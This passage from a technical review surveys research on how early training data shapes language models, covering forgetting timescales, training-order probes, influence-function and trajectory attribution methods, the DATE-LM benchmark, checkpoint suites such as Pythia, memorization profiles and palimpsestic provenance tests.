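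These findings are compatible with the German trace. Plantinga and colleagues' models learned French well, and those that had started with German reached 80 percent accuracy on German in 30 percent fewer steps than models that had started with French. They kept something from their early training and could still learn. The blurred images did lasting harm, perhaps because they taught low-level features that were wrong for clear images, whereas speech in one language teaches many features that are useful for another. This explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments varied only the usefulness of early features.

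### How long hidden traces last

A hidden trace can also disappear eventually. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with several equivalent ways to express each symbol, then continued training on text that used only half of those ways. The models quickly stopped producing the missing forms but continued to understand them for orders of magnitude more steps, until that ability faded too. Similarly, a model trained only on American spelling from some point on might soon stop writing "colour" but still understand it when reading.

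Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. A consistent push moves a weight by about ηt after t steps at learning rate η. Random pushes partly cancel, so they move it by only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance d is therefore

consistent push: t ≈ d/η

random pushes: t ≈ (d/η)²

With a tenth of the learning rate, active suppression takes 10 times as long to remove something from a model, and accumulated noise takes 100 times as long. In experiments with three learning rates, the loss of behaviour followed the first rule and the loss of internal representations followed the second. This suggests that training actively suppresses the behaviour, while the representations are lost through accumulated noise. Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner when the AdamW timescale was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken.

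The models' head start in relearning also shrank. At first they relearned most levels of the grammar faster than a new network with random weights could learn them, but after the longest training they relearned three of the four levels more slowly than the new network. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued training made the missing forms less and less probable, and relearning had to reverse this. A new network has no such training to reverse, so the comparison is imperfect, and slow relearning doesn't prove that a model has no trace of the grammar left.

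The same sequence appeared in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model lost its ability to write good French within 100 steps. Its internal ability to distinguish real French sentences from shuffled ones faded only after that. Training on French again restored the language immediately if it started before this internal ability began to fade, but relearning was much slower if it started afterwards.

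This makes it harder to call the German trace imprinting. The similarity measure had flattened after about 15,000 French updates, but the traces in Luo and colleagues' models also stayed nearly constant for a long time before they faded. However, the lowest layers of a speech model probably remain useful for French, so continued training may preserve them even though it doesn't preserve unused grammar rules. Training on French for much longer would test whether the German trace lasts.

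### Reading the order of training from inside a model

A model's internal states can also reveal roughly when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with made-up aliases, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the groups one after another. They then recorded its internal states as it read questions about the aliases, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell aliases in the first group from those in the last.

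The probe was right about 90 percent of the time on aliases it hadn't been trained on. When the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, probes did no better than the 50 percent expected by chance, so the signal came from the order of training, not from differences between the groups.

The researchers then trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63 percent, with most of the drop in the first few passes. It seems to have levelled off, although longer training might still remove the signal. The signal reflects the amount of training as well as its order. Training on one group again made that group look the most recent, and training on a group for longer also made it look more recent. The experiments involved only fine-tuning, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and don't show whether a model keeps a similar record of its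 pretraining.

A readable trace need not affect what a model does. Suppose part of its internal state is two numbers, x and y, and its answer depends only on x. A probe could learn to read y perfectly, but changing y would not change the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such a case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the internal state that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts didn't affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

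Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can use information about training order. They trained a model in two stages, then fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for about 80 percent of the aliases left out of the fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning may have taught the model to use a signal it had previously ignored, and the researchers don't claim that models ordinarily use it.

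Amnesic probing is one way to test whether a model uses the information that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes it as removing that information and measuring whether behaviour changes. The removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact. For training order, researchers could train a model on one fact early and a contradictory fact late, remove the signal that separates early from late material, and check whether the model still prefers the same fact.

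## Estimating early influence without retraining

Measuring how each of a million documents affected a large model would take too much compute with twin runs. Training-data attribution methods instead estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, usually from the original run alone. The best-known method ignores when an example appeared in training, so it can't tell an early influence from a late one.

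### The classical influence function

Influence functions go back to work in the 1970s on data points that have an unusual effect on a regression. They estimate how much the loss on a test text v would rise if the training data had not included example z:

influence of z on v = ∇L(v; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here θ is the finished weights, and H is the curvature of the total training loss in every direction. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the gradient on z, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement of the weights, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The gradient on v then converts that movement into a change in the loss on v.

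Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient on z is 2, the curvature is 100 and the gradient on v is 3. Without z, the weight would settle 2/100 = 0.02 from its current value, and the loss on v would be about 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 nats higher.

All three quantities come from the finished model, and the formula contains no step number. Two identical copies of a passage therefore get the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. This follows from assuming that training continues until it reaches a single best set of weights, which wouldn't depend on the order of the data. The assumption fails for language models because their loss has many low points and they usually go through most of their data only once.

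### Carrying an effect through later training

A trajectory-specific estimate asks what would have happened if the model had skipped z at step s and then trained on everything else in the same order. Hara and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, made the calculation fast enough for language models. The approximation is

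effect ≈ η_s ∇L(v; θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) ∇L(z; θ_s)

where η_s is the learning rate at step s, H_k is the curvature of the loss on the batch at step k, and I leaves a direction unchanged. The example's update starts on the right. Each later step then multiplies it by one factor, and the gradient on v converts whatever remains at the end into a change in loss. With one weight, each factor is 1 − ηh, the same quantity that determines whether two slightly different runs come together or drift apart.

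The table follows an early update in two directions. The factor is 0.99 in the direction where later data constrain the weights fairly strongly, and 0.9999 in the direction where they hardly do. At a learning rate of 0.0003, these factors correspond to curvatures of about 33 and 0.33. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured from a model.

| Steps since the example | Effect left, factor 0.99 | Effect left, factor 0.9999 | Effect left if half was in each direction |
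|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 68% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 45% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | 37% | 18% |

Early influence persists in directions that later data barely constrain. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. Its influence shrinks if many similar documents follow, because the model learns much the same things from them, but more of it lasts if the document remains one of the few on the subject.

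A slow decay is easy to mistake for imprinting. The effect decays toward zero in both directions, but in the last column it falls only from 48 to 45 percent between 500 and 1,000 steps, which could look like a plateau.

The same arithmetic explains what happened to timing in the classical formula. Suppose that the model met z at every step, forever. The surviving effects would add up to

η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … = 1/h

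which is the inverse curvature. So the classical score corresponds to an example that the model keeps seeing until training settles, and no part of it belongs to a particular step.

Computing the curvature exactly is impractical for a model with hundreds of millions of weights. Wang and colleagues save a compressed gradient for each training example and work backwards from the last step, estimating the curvature from the gradients themselves. This estimate can never be negative, so it leaves out downward curvature in the loss. Such curvature is one reason small differences between runs grow. The method also treats AdamW-style training as if it used the basic training step. It may therefore describe how a model gradually loses what it learned specifically from an early text, but is poorly suited to predicting the drift that Speck and Shepard found in their altered runs.

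### Which steps matter most

Wang and colleagues applied the method to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 percent of its usual data. They averaged the influence of each batch on the final loss on unseen text. Influence was very high for a brief period at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually.

They attribute the early peak to large gradients that shrink quickly early in training. Later gradients are too small to erase much of what the first batches did. But the scores divide each batch's influence by its learning rate, which exaggerates the importance of the warm-up. A batch used at a hundredth of the peak learning rate had a hundredth of the actual effect of a batch with the same score used at the peak rate.

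An experiment with real training gives better evidence that the start of a run matters. During parts of the run, the researchers selected batches whose gradients matched those of a sample of validation text. Selecting batches only at the start, for less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout. Selecting them in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave nearly all of the full improvement.

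This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that models forgot passages from the first quarter of training, because better early batches can speed up general learning even if the model later forgets their wording. The experiment measured overall performance, so it can't show how long the influence of any particular text lasted.

The estimates remain largely untested for early examples. Wang and colleagues compared them with retraining on a small network that classified handwritten digits. They trained for three passes over the data and removed one image either from the last pass or from all three. The trajectory estimates ranked the images' effects well, while classical influence functions ranked them poorly. However, the most relevant test would remove an image only from the first pass and let the later passes weaken the effect.

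Speck and Shepard's runs could provide a similar test for language models. An accurate estimate for their passage about the invented musician should be near 0.039 nats after 50 steps and below about 0.024 at the end. If it weren't, researchers would have reason to distrust the method on passages for which nobody has trained a twin.

### Influence that changes sign

A text can help a model at one stage of learning and hinder it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence separately at each checkpoint. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the checkpoint's weights and checks whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together across the copies. If the losses move together, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other.

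Their theory predicts that influence changes most when a model moves from one stage to the next. Suppose that a share p of the altered copies still behaves as in the old stage and the rest as in the new one. The transition then adds

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on the first example) × (change in loss on the second)

to the relationship between the two losses. The first part is largest when p is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. If the transition lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, the product is negative, and influence can change sign.

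Lee and colleagues tested this on a tiny network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow while it was learning what animals have in common. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn.

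Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the settings for the published comparison by how well the estimates matched the retraining results. A separate mathematical derivation, which doesn't have this problem, gave the same pattern.

They also removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, starting at different points. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped most around pass 6,000, as the estimates had predicted. For the sparrow, the most sensitive period came earlier. These tests confirm that timing matters, but the loss was measured only during the 100 passes without the dog, so they don't show whether a gap at pass 3,000 still made a difference at the end of training, after pass 10,000.

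Lee and colleagues followed the effects for longer in a small language model with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps. They studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "Harrington" after "Gizmo" because the two words have already appeared together. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on such patterns by four for 500 steps, which made the model learn more from them during that window.

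In the unaltered run, the internal components responsible for induction formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in windows that began at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, in one case by about step 5,000. Extra weight in windows that began at step 0 or 1,000 delayed them or kept them from forming stably. These early windows ended by step 1,500, so their effect was still visible thousands of steps later, and it was the opposite of what one would normally expect from extra practice.

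Lee and colleagues argue that the differences must come from the timing because all the runs had the same starting weights and data order. But even a tiny disturbance can make otherwise identical runs diverge, and the study reports only one run for each window. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, and adding a control that puts extra weight on another kind of token, would show how much of the delay was specific to induction.

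Sign changes also complicate scores that add up an example's influence over a whole run. A passage that appears ten times might help at first and do harm later, so its total could be close to zero even if every appearance had a large effect. A separate estimate for each appearance is better for measuring early influence.

A stage-by-stage score measures how sensitive the model is to an example at a particular checkpoint. Researchers can calculate it even for an example the model hasn't been trained on yet, so it isn't a persistence curve. The trajectory-specific estimate does track the effect of one exposure through later training, and Wang and colleagues can calculate it for intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one.

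### Movement towards the final weights

Both methods require a choice of test text, which is awkward for pretraining because it is supposed to produce general abilities. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid the choice by scoring a batch by how much closer it moves the weights to where they end up:

score of batch B_t = ‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²

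The double bars mean straight-line distance, and θ* stands for the final weights. If a batch reduces the squared distance from 100 to 99, its score is 1. Over a whole run, the scores add up to the squared distance between the starting and final weights. A further approximation divides each batch's score among its examples.

Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 Pythia training runs, including several that differed only in random seed. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average scores peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Texts about literature scored relatively high early in training, and texts about science and computing scored higher later. Near the end, 8 to 10 percent of examples had negative scores, meaning they pushed the weights away from their final values.

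These scores don't establish that literature has more early influence on the finished model, because an update can bring the weights closer to their final values without bringing the model's behaviour closer to its final behaviour. In the earlier example, a model multiplies its input by two weights, the right output equals the input, and the final weights are (1, 1). At (2, 0.5) the model already gives the right answer, and its squared distance from the final weights is 1.25. An update to (1, 0.5) reduces the squared distance to 0.25 and so scores 1, but the model now outputs only half of what it should. An update to (1.5, 0.67) scores 0.89 and barely changes the output.

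Speck and Shepard saw a similar separation in language models, where prose and random characters moved the finished weights about equally far. Their results also raise a problem with using the final weights as a fixed destination, because a run without a given example would have been heading toward different weights. Nishida and colleagues' score measures progress along the path that training took, and it can't be used to determine where training would have gone without the example.

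Their own checks support this narrower interpretation:

- When they measured distance to the weights at step 30,000 instead of the final weights, the ranking of examples partly reversed, with a correlation of −0.55 between the two sets of scores. Some of this follows from the definition, because four of the five stretches of training they compared came after step 30,000, when the model was moving away from that point. Using step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking.
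- When they scored examples by their expected effect on the loss for a particular subject, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.
- The scores came from saved checkpoints because the weights at every step weren't available. In a small model where the researchers could calculate exact scores, the correlation with the approximation was 0.95 late in training but only 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

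The last result is a particular problem for research on early influence, because the approximation is least accurate for early training. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that distance doesn't directly measure behaviour, and that testing the effect of a different data mixture would require training a model on it. Their scores may still be useful for choosing which mixtures to test.

### Comparing estimates with removal and retraining

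Researchers can check an attribution method by removing the examples it ranks highest, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that includes such tests for fine-tuned language models.

In one test, researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed the 30 examples that a method ranked as most likely to be unsafe and fine-tuned the model again. They compared LESS, an attribution method based on gradient similarity, with three alternatives, including WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst safety rating in four of the nine combinations of model and test.

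| Model and test | All unsafe examples included | Without LESS's top 30 | Without WildGuard's top 30 | No unsafe examples included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, ToxicChat | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Pythia 1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxicChat | 40.7 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

Some of these numbers are hard to explain as effects of the removed data. In the second row, removing suspected unsafe examples left the model less safe than keeping them all. In the third, removing 30 examples made the model safer than removing all 97 unsafe ones. Variation between training runs is a likely explanation, since each figure averages five sets of answers rather than five training runs. The experiment also had no control that removed 30 random examples.

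The ranking of the methods is more convincing. LESS produced the lowest rate of unsafe answers in all nine combinations. If the four methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a method chosen in advance would come first in all nine about once in 260,000 attempts. So the attribution method probably did pick more consequential examples, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

In a second test, researchers taught models false facts, for example by replacing "Microsoft" with "Google" in some training answers. They selected questions that a model consistently answered with the false fact, removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each subject, and retrained the model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, false answers fell to 1 percent when the researchers ranked examples with a simple comparison of gradient directions, and to 27 percent when they used BM25, a standard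 search method based on shared words.

The starting rate was 100 percent by construction, so some of the fall might have happened without any removal, as it did when Nadkarni and colleagues retrained on unaltered data. The difference between the two methods is more informative than the fall itself. The gaps were narrower on the smaller models. EKFAC, an approximation of the classical influence function, did slightly worse there than the simple comparison of gradients, so including the curvature didn't help.

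Finding a text that states a fact is also different from finding one that the model's answer depends on. On an older set of questions, BM25 placed 87 percent of the texts that supported an answer among its top 50 results for the 8-billion-parameter model, while LESS placed only 4 percent there. When the researchers removed each method's top ten texts and trained the model again, it answered 39 percent of the questions correctly without BM25's texts and 29 percent without LESS's. The texts that LESS chose apparently mattered more to the answers, even though few of them stated the facts.

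Attribution worked less well for choosing pretraining data. Jiao and colleagues selected 100,000 examples to briefly continue training a 1-billion-parameter model. When training started from the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy was 49.8 percent with random selection, 50.3 percent with a gradient-based attribution method, and 50.6 percent with a simple classifier of educational value. The gradient-based method took about 11 times as much compute as random selection.

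Jiao and colleagues don't test timing. In their removal experiments, they fine-tuned models for five passes through a small dataset, so no example was followed by a long stretch of later training. A method that does well on the benchmark may therefore still fail to estimate the influence of a document from the first week of pretraining.

### When the model affects its later training data

All these estimates assume that the later data would have been the same without the early example. This assumption is reasonable for pretraining on a fixed collection of text. But in reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on its own answers, so an early example can change what the model writes and thus what it trains on next.

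*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an early example. Both skip the example's update. Replay then keeps all the later data from the original log, while the other method lets the changed model collect new data.

An example adapted from one of Rege's proofs shows the difference. Suppose a chatbot trains on a sample conversation and then writes one answer, which is either polite or blunt. It trains on that answer so heavily that it keeps the same style from then on. The chance of a polite answer is 50 percent with the sample conversation and 12 percent without it.

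The answer in the original run happened to be polite, so a researcher who replays the log without the sample conversation still trains the chatbot on that polite answer. The chatbot ends up polite, and the conversation seems to have had no effect. If the chatbot writes a new answer instead, removing the conversation lowers its chance of ending up polite from 50 to 12 percent.

More replays wouldn't help. The polite log always produces a polite chatbot and the blunt log a blunt one, with or without the sample conversation. The missing information is how the conversation changes the chance of getting each log. Rege shows that, for a very small change in the weight of an example,

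full effect = average replay effect + effect of changing which data arrive

In the chatbot example, the first term is zero and the second accounts for everything.

Replay can even get the direction of an influence wrong. Rege constructs a case in which a learner chooses between two slot machines and has just won on the first. The learner updates more when it wins on a machine it was unlikely to choose. Giving the first win more weight makes the learner more likely to choose the first machine again, but replay keeps the second choice fixed. If that choice was the first machine, a second win is less surprising and produces a smaller update. If it was the other machine, a win is more surprising and pushes the learner further from the first. In both cases, replay suggests that the first win makes the learner *less* likely to prefer the first machine in the end.

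With new data, the learner chooses the first machine more often in the second round, and this outweighs the change in the size of the updates. If the machines pay out 100 and 95 percent of the time and the second update has a step size of 1.5, Rege's formulas give an effect of −0.017 for replay and +0.225 with new data, per unit of extra weight on the first win.

That case arises only when updates are large. When the learning rate is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice, the gap between the two effects shrinks in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Replay can then be a good approximation, at least over a limited number of rounds. The many updates of a long post-training run might still add up to a substantial gap.

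Logged data can also be enough if the model affects later data only through its choices, and the researcher knows the probability of each choice before and after the change. In the chatbot example, a polite answer gets a weight of 12/50 = 0.24 and a blunt one 88/50 = 1.76. Averaging over many logged runs with these weights gives the correct 12 percent.

The weight of a language model's whole answer is the product of such ratios over all its tokens. If a change made each of 500 tokens 2 percent more likely, the answer would get a weight of about 20,000, and a few answers like this could dominate the average. The method also fails if the model affects its data in a way the log doesn't capture, for example if developers tested each checkpoint privately and chose the next prompts based on the results.

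Rege also describes a compromise in which the data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds, then follow the original model's probabilities. To measure the influence directly, researchers can restart training from a checkpoint just before the example, with and without its update, and let each model generate its own answers. Each version needs several runs, because chance alone can produce a polite answer in one run and a blunt one in another.

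## Following behaviour through saved checkpoints

When developers publish enough of a model's checkpoints, researchers can measure how its behaviour changed during training without retraining anything. This takes far less compute than a twin run, but makes it much harder to learn what caused a change.

### What a checkpoint suite provides

A checkpoint suite is a published set of saved models, ideally with the data they trained on and the order of that data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia, a widely used example, for research on training. They trained each of its eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order.

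Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A tool rebuilds the batch from any step, so a researcher can look up exactly which data a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

Researchers in 2026 still use Pythia, often alongside newer models trained on much more text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for example, uses about 20 checkpoints per model from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the LLM360 project. The newer suites tend to have fewer checkpoints from the start of training. For *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed several checkpoints around step 1,000, and ruled out most suites for lack of them.

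Access to data varies too. Ettinger and colleagues published the exact tokens that Olmo 3's base model trained on. *SwaFlow* (2026) introduces a suite of models that generate text by gradually transforming noise. The suite includes 386 full training states, the data order and a document index, so anyone can recreate the data used at any training step.

| Suite | Available checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 11 up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
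| OLMo 2 1B | 6 before step 30,000 in the main run, plus a separate early run with one every 1,000 steps |
| Olmo 3 | None between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| TinyLlama | First one after 5,000 steps (10 billion tokens) |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps (94 billion tokens) |
| SwaFlow | Every 20 to 40 billion tokens |

### Asking every checkpoint the same questions

To follow a behaviour, researchers run the same tests on each checkpoint. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for stereotypes, using more than 780 checkpoints. Its tests contain pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and another that calls them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

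They also tried a test that requires the model to write an answer, but early checkpoints often produced nothing valid, even after five worked examples. Probabilities are available from step 0 and can show progress before the model's answers change. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 5 to 40 percent while a wrong option stays at 45. The model gives the wrong answer throughout, but the log-probability of the right one has risen by 2.1 nats.

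Even when measured by probabilities, an ability can appear later than it developed inside the model. This is because the model must also learn its readout, the final set of weights that converts its internal state into a score for every token. At training step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, He and colleagues could tell almost perfectly from the internal state whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. In small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, a faster readout closed a similar gap sooner. The lag is largest very early in training, so it mainly affects claims about what a model learned first.

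In OLMo 2 1B, the bias score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7 percent of pretraining, and then stayed fairly level through post-training. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. This may be right, but the early rise doesn't show that early text made the stereotypes last. The model's preferences correlated with how often the words occur together in its training data, and training on such data continued until the end. The score could have stayed level because nothing erased the early learning or because later text kept renewing it.

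An experiment with Pythia suggests that later text matters a great deal. Biderman and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint and repeated the last 7 percent of training, or 21 billion tokens, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test of whether models link pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways, all four retrained model sizes made fewer stereotyped choices than the originals. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

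Late data could therefore reverse a preference that the model had acquired over the first 93 percent of training. But the change to the data was drastic, and the experiment didn't include an equally large change early in training. The researchers also didn't return the models to ordinary text to see how long the effect lasted. For one model they also tried changing the last 21 percent, but that change both started earlier and covered more data.

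### Why a date doesn't identify a cause

Because Pythia's data order is public, researchers can compare a model's behaviour at each checkpoint with the data it has been trained on so far. Biderman and colleagues counted how often the key terms in arithmetic and trivia questions had appeared in the data up to each checkpoint. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions with more frequent terms only after about step 65,000. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern throughout training.

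The change around step 65,000 could be due to the batches just before it, the 136 billion tokens the models had read by then, or the lower learning rate at that point in the schedule. In a run with a single data order, a given step always combines the same recent text, amount of training and learning rate. More checkpoints from that run can therefore date the change more precisely, but they can't separate these causes.

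Van der Wal and colleagues trained models with different seeds, which changed the data order, and found that the main phases of learning came at about the same steps. A particular batch is therefore unlikely to explain those phases. However, all their runs of a given size used the same learning-rate schedule, so separating the schedule's effect from general progress would require runs with different schedules.

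The problem is especially clear when training enters a new stage. *How2Everything* (2026) reports how well OLMo 2 checkpoints write step-by-step instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of pretraining, then to 22.3 after midtraining. Midtraining changes the data and also lowers the learning rate towards zero, so the jump alone doesn't show how much the new data contributed.

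### Comparing seen and unseen batches

Lesci and colleagues get around much of this problem by comparing two pieces of text at the same checkpoints, one that the model has trained on and one that it hasn't. General progress and the learning-rate schedule affect both. Suppose that the loss on a batch was 3.20 just before the model trained on it and 3.05 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the loss on an unseen batch fell from 3.20 to 3.12. Then

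effect = (3.20 − 3.05) − (3.20 − 3.12) = 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 nats

About half of the improvement on the first batch would have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and in the notation of Lesci and colleagues the estimate is

τ = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

Here Y is the average log-probability of the text, c is the checkpoint, g is the step at which the model trained on the batch, and ∞ marks text the model never trained on.

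Measuring the loss before training corrects for differences in difficulty between the batches. If the seen batch had been slightly harder and its loss had fallen from 3.25 to 3.10, comparing only the final losses of the seen and unseen batches would give an effect of just 0.02. Subtracting each batch's starting loss from its final loss before comparing them still gives 0.07.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the seen batch would have improved as much as the unseen one if the model had never trained on it. Shuffling the data makes this plausible, but the assumption can fail if the two sets of text differ. For example, if the unseen text included copies of passages from the training data, its loss would fall too far and the estimated effect would be too small. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it, which is false if the model has already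 trained on a copy of the same text. Lesci and colleagues reduced the risk of such duplicates by using the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

Subtracting the improvement on unseen text also removes any general benefit from the batch. If a batch of clear English prose made the model better at all English, the loss would fall on both the batch and the unseen text, and the subtraction would cancel that benefit. The method therefore measures how well the model retains a batch, which is only one part of the batch's influence.

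### Memorization profiles

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to 100 sequences from each 1,000-step stretch of training, with 2,000 unseen sequences for comparison. They call the result a memorization profile, a grid with a row for each stretch of data and a column for each checkpoint, so each row is a persistence curve. Their main analysis stops at step 95,000, around when the models began a second pass through the data.

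At the first checkpoint after exposure, memorisation was strongest for text from early in training. By step 95,000, however, it was strongest for the most recent text and no longer statistically significant for many earlier stretches. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both results. When it is high, each batch changes the weights more, so a new batch has a larger initial effect, but later batches also overwrite more of it. Wei and colleagues also found a recency effect when they inserted the same passages at different times.

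Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the smallest model showed no lasting effect. The memorisation profiles were similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's profile largely predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model.

When the researchers averaged over all the stretches of data, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after exposure. Imprinting would produce this pattern, but the average covers different text at different points. The value for 10,000 steps after exposure can include text from almost the whole period, while the value for 80,000 steps can include only text from the first 15,000 steps. This change in the text being averaged could hide some continued fading.

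A single row of the grid avoids this problem. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) reproduces the curve for text from around step 60,000 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect peaked at about 0.06, then settled between 0.015 and 0.02, roughly a quarter to a third of the peak. But part of the flat stretch falls in the second pass, when the model was trained again on some of the same text.

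### Why Pythia's first test found no effect of order

Biderman and colleagues tested whether a text's position in training affects memorization and concluded that it has little effect. They gave finished models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorized sequences in each batch very closely fit a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate.

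Lesci and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the statistics and the measure of memorization. The exact-match requirement is a likely reason, as Bergsma and colleagues suggested. Potts had also suspected that using only the opening of each sequence contributed, but later tests showed that the effect of order is strongest there.

The statistical comparison also seems poorly suited to finding a gradual trend, because it pools the counts from all batches and ignores their order. Suppose the average number of memorized sequences per batch rises steadily from 4.75 at the start of training to 5.25 at the end. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, and here the pooled counts would have a variance of 5.02 and a mean of 5, a difference too small to see in a plot. If the rate had doubled during training, the variance would have been nearly 20 percent above the mean.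 The good fit is therefore evidence against a large effect of order, but not against a small one.

### A faint record of the training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found such a small effect. They wanted to let a developer prove that someone else's model derives from the developer's own. In their test, the developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of training sequences, then checks whether these probabilities correlate with the order in which the original model was trained on the sequences. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities removes much of the variation that arises because some sequences are easier to predict than others.

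Since developers shuffle their data, a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation between a sequence's position in training and the probability the model assigns it. This held in the tests. Models from the run itself tended to assign higher probabilities to sequences from later in training, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that position accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in probability.

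Detecting such small correlations takes a lot of text. With n sequences, a correlation r is about r√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore only one standard error from zero with 10,000 sequences, which is indistinguishable from chance, but ten standard errors from zero with a million.

The test exposed a mistake in Pythia. The 2.8-billion-parameter model labelled as trained on deduplicated data showed no correlation with the order of that data, but a very clear correlation with the order of the original Pile. Anyone who matched its checkpoints to the deduplicated batches would have been studying the wrong text.

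The record often remains after further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. For all but six, a correlation as strong as the observed one would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Four of the six were small Pythia models, and three of those four had become much worse at predicting pretraining text, so fine-tuning had damaged them more generally.

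The researchers also tested how much of the order remained after more pretraining. The last column below is calculated from the published p-values and sample sizes.

| Model | Training since the text whose order they tested | p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70,000 steps (147 billion tokens) | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | about 0.09 |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | below 10⁻¹⁰ | at least 0.006 |
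| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2,300 billion tokens | below 10⁻⁴ | at least 0.002 |

The rows show that a trace of the training order can last through a great deal of later training. They don't form a persistence curve, because they come from different models and data.

The positive correlation is a recency gradient, meaning that the model gives later text higher probabilities. If early text had an especially strong influence on the model, it should have higher probabilities than later text, and the correlation would be negative. The direction fits the probe results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which retraining the model on an old group of facts made that group look the most recent. They found the same signal when the model saw each training example only once.

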